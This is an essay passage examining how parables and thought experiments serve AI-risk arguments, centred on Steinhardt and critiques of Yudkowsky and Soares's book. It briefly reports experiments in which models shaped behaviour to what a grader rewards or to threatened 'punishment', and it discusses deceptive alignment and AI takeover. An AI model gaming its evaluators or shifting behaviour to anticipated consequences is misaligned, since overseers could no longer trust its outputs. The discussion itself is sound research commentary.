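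Some of what the story describes has since appeared in experiments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found with versions of o3 that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on what it believes its grader rewards. The experiment did not show deceptive alignment, in which a model protects a separate goal until after training. But a story that was hard to take seriously in 2022 had described a kind of behaviour that researchers could later look for.

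*Anchor weights for ML* puts numbers on how much Steinhardt relied on such stories. He gave current systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as brains and economies 3, and thought experiments 2, a little under a fifth of the total once the much smaller weights for everything else are included. He considered it indefensible to favour either current systems or thought experiments over the other by five to one. A commenter objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, since AI may resemble people in some respects and not in others. That seems right, but the weights do show that Steinhardt used the stories alongside other evidence. In *More Is Different for AI*, he writes that he disagrees with the philosophical approach most about experiments, because he thinks well-chosen ones on current systems can reveal a lot about future systems.

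### Parables in place of premises

The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is partly about whether Yudkowsky and Soares used stories where they needed arguments. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is a story, and one of the book's three parts tells of a fictional AI called Sable. In the chapter that explains why AI would end up with the wrong goals, Barnett and colleagues counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth and more than 1,400 words about an invented company that trains an AI called Mink, but found "effectively zero empirical research". They complain that the book does not state its premises clearly, which makes the argument hard to answer.

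Other reviewers agreed. Collier found the book full of examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* said the book offered "a daisy chain of thought experiments" where an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence. Readers who share Norton's view would probably make the same complaints.

Barnett and colleagues make two demands. The more reasonable one is that anyone who offers a story as a reason to believe something should be able to state its premises. They also want evidence from existing AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum fairly replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so an argument about structure can be legitimate without a present-day example. The commenter added that when researchers do produce an example, critics dismiss it as artificial.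 But a structural argument still needs premises that we have reason to believe, and the story of Mink doesn't give us that reason.

Barnett and colleagues also use stories to argue. To show that hidden malice is an implausible explanation of friendly behaviour, they imagine a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, perhaps out of generosity and perhaps to poison everyone. Without specific evidence, nobody would believe the cookies were poisoned. This example has an advantage over dragons because readers know a great deal about colleagues and cookies. But poison seems implausible partly because of long experience of how rarely colleagues kill each other, and nobody has that kind of record for superintelligent AI. Gendler's question about whether readers have the right experience is therefore as awkward for the critics as it is for Yudkowsky and Soares.

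Defenders of the book can say that its stories have a different purpose. A supportive *Book Review* on LessWrong points out that the core ideas will be new to the vast majority of potential readers, though regular readers of the subject have probably met many of the "intuition pumps" already. A parable may be the easiest way for a newcomer to start understanding an argument. However, Transformer's *Book Review* says the book should be a wake-up call but calls it a chore to read.

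We can't tell from reviews whether the parables changed anyone's mind, or changed it more than a list of premises would have. To find out, researchers would need to give one group of readers the story and another only its premises, then compare their beliefs immediately and some weeks later. They would also need to ask which premises each group could still state, because a story that made readers more worried but less able to say why would be persuasive but not a good way to teach an argument.

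One reviewer has reported changing their mind for a different reason. In an update to Changing Lanes' reposted *Book Review*, the reviewer still has a low opinion of the book's prose but takes the risk more seriously because of an experiment. AI models judged identical material positively about 74 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent of the time when warned that positive judgements would lead to "punishment". The reviewer concluded that these models adjust their behaviour to the consequences they anticipate, which is "not yet a goal" but comes closer to one.

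### From a story to a forecast

The stories are least suited to forecasting. Added details make a story easier to picture, but they can't make it more probable. If someone gives each of the five premises in the unchosen-goal version of the paperclip argument a probability of 0.9, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. At 0.8 each, it is about 0.33. This isn't the probability of a catastrophe, which could also happen in ways the story leaves out. But a reader who finds every step convincing may not notice how much doubt has built up by the end.

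Lawfare's review of the 2025 book makes a similar point without numbers. It calls the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A storyteller has to answer all three to reach the ending, and is free to choose the answers.

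Steinhardt compares the situation with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that Enrico Fermi built layer by layer in Chicago. The pile would do nothing at 56 layers, but at 57, if left alone, it would kill everyone nearby within two hours. Someone who had only watched the smaller piles would have seen no reason to worry. They could have learned of the danger from a story about a deadly pile, but not which layer to stop at. Fermi knew because he had a theory of the reaction and measured it as the pile grew, and he had cadmium rods ready to slow it down.
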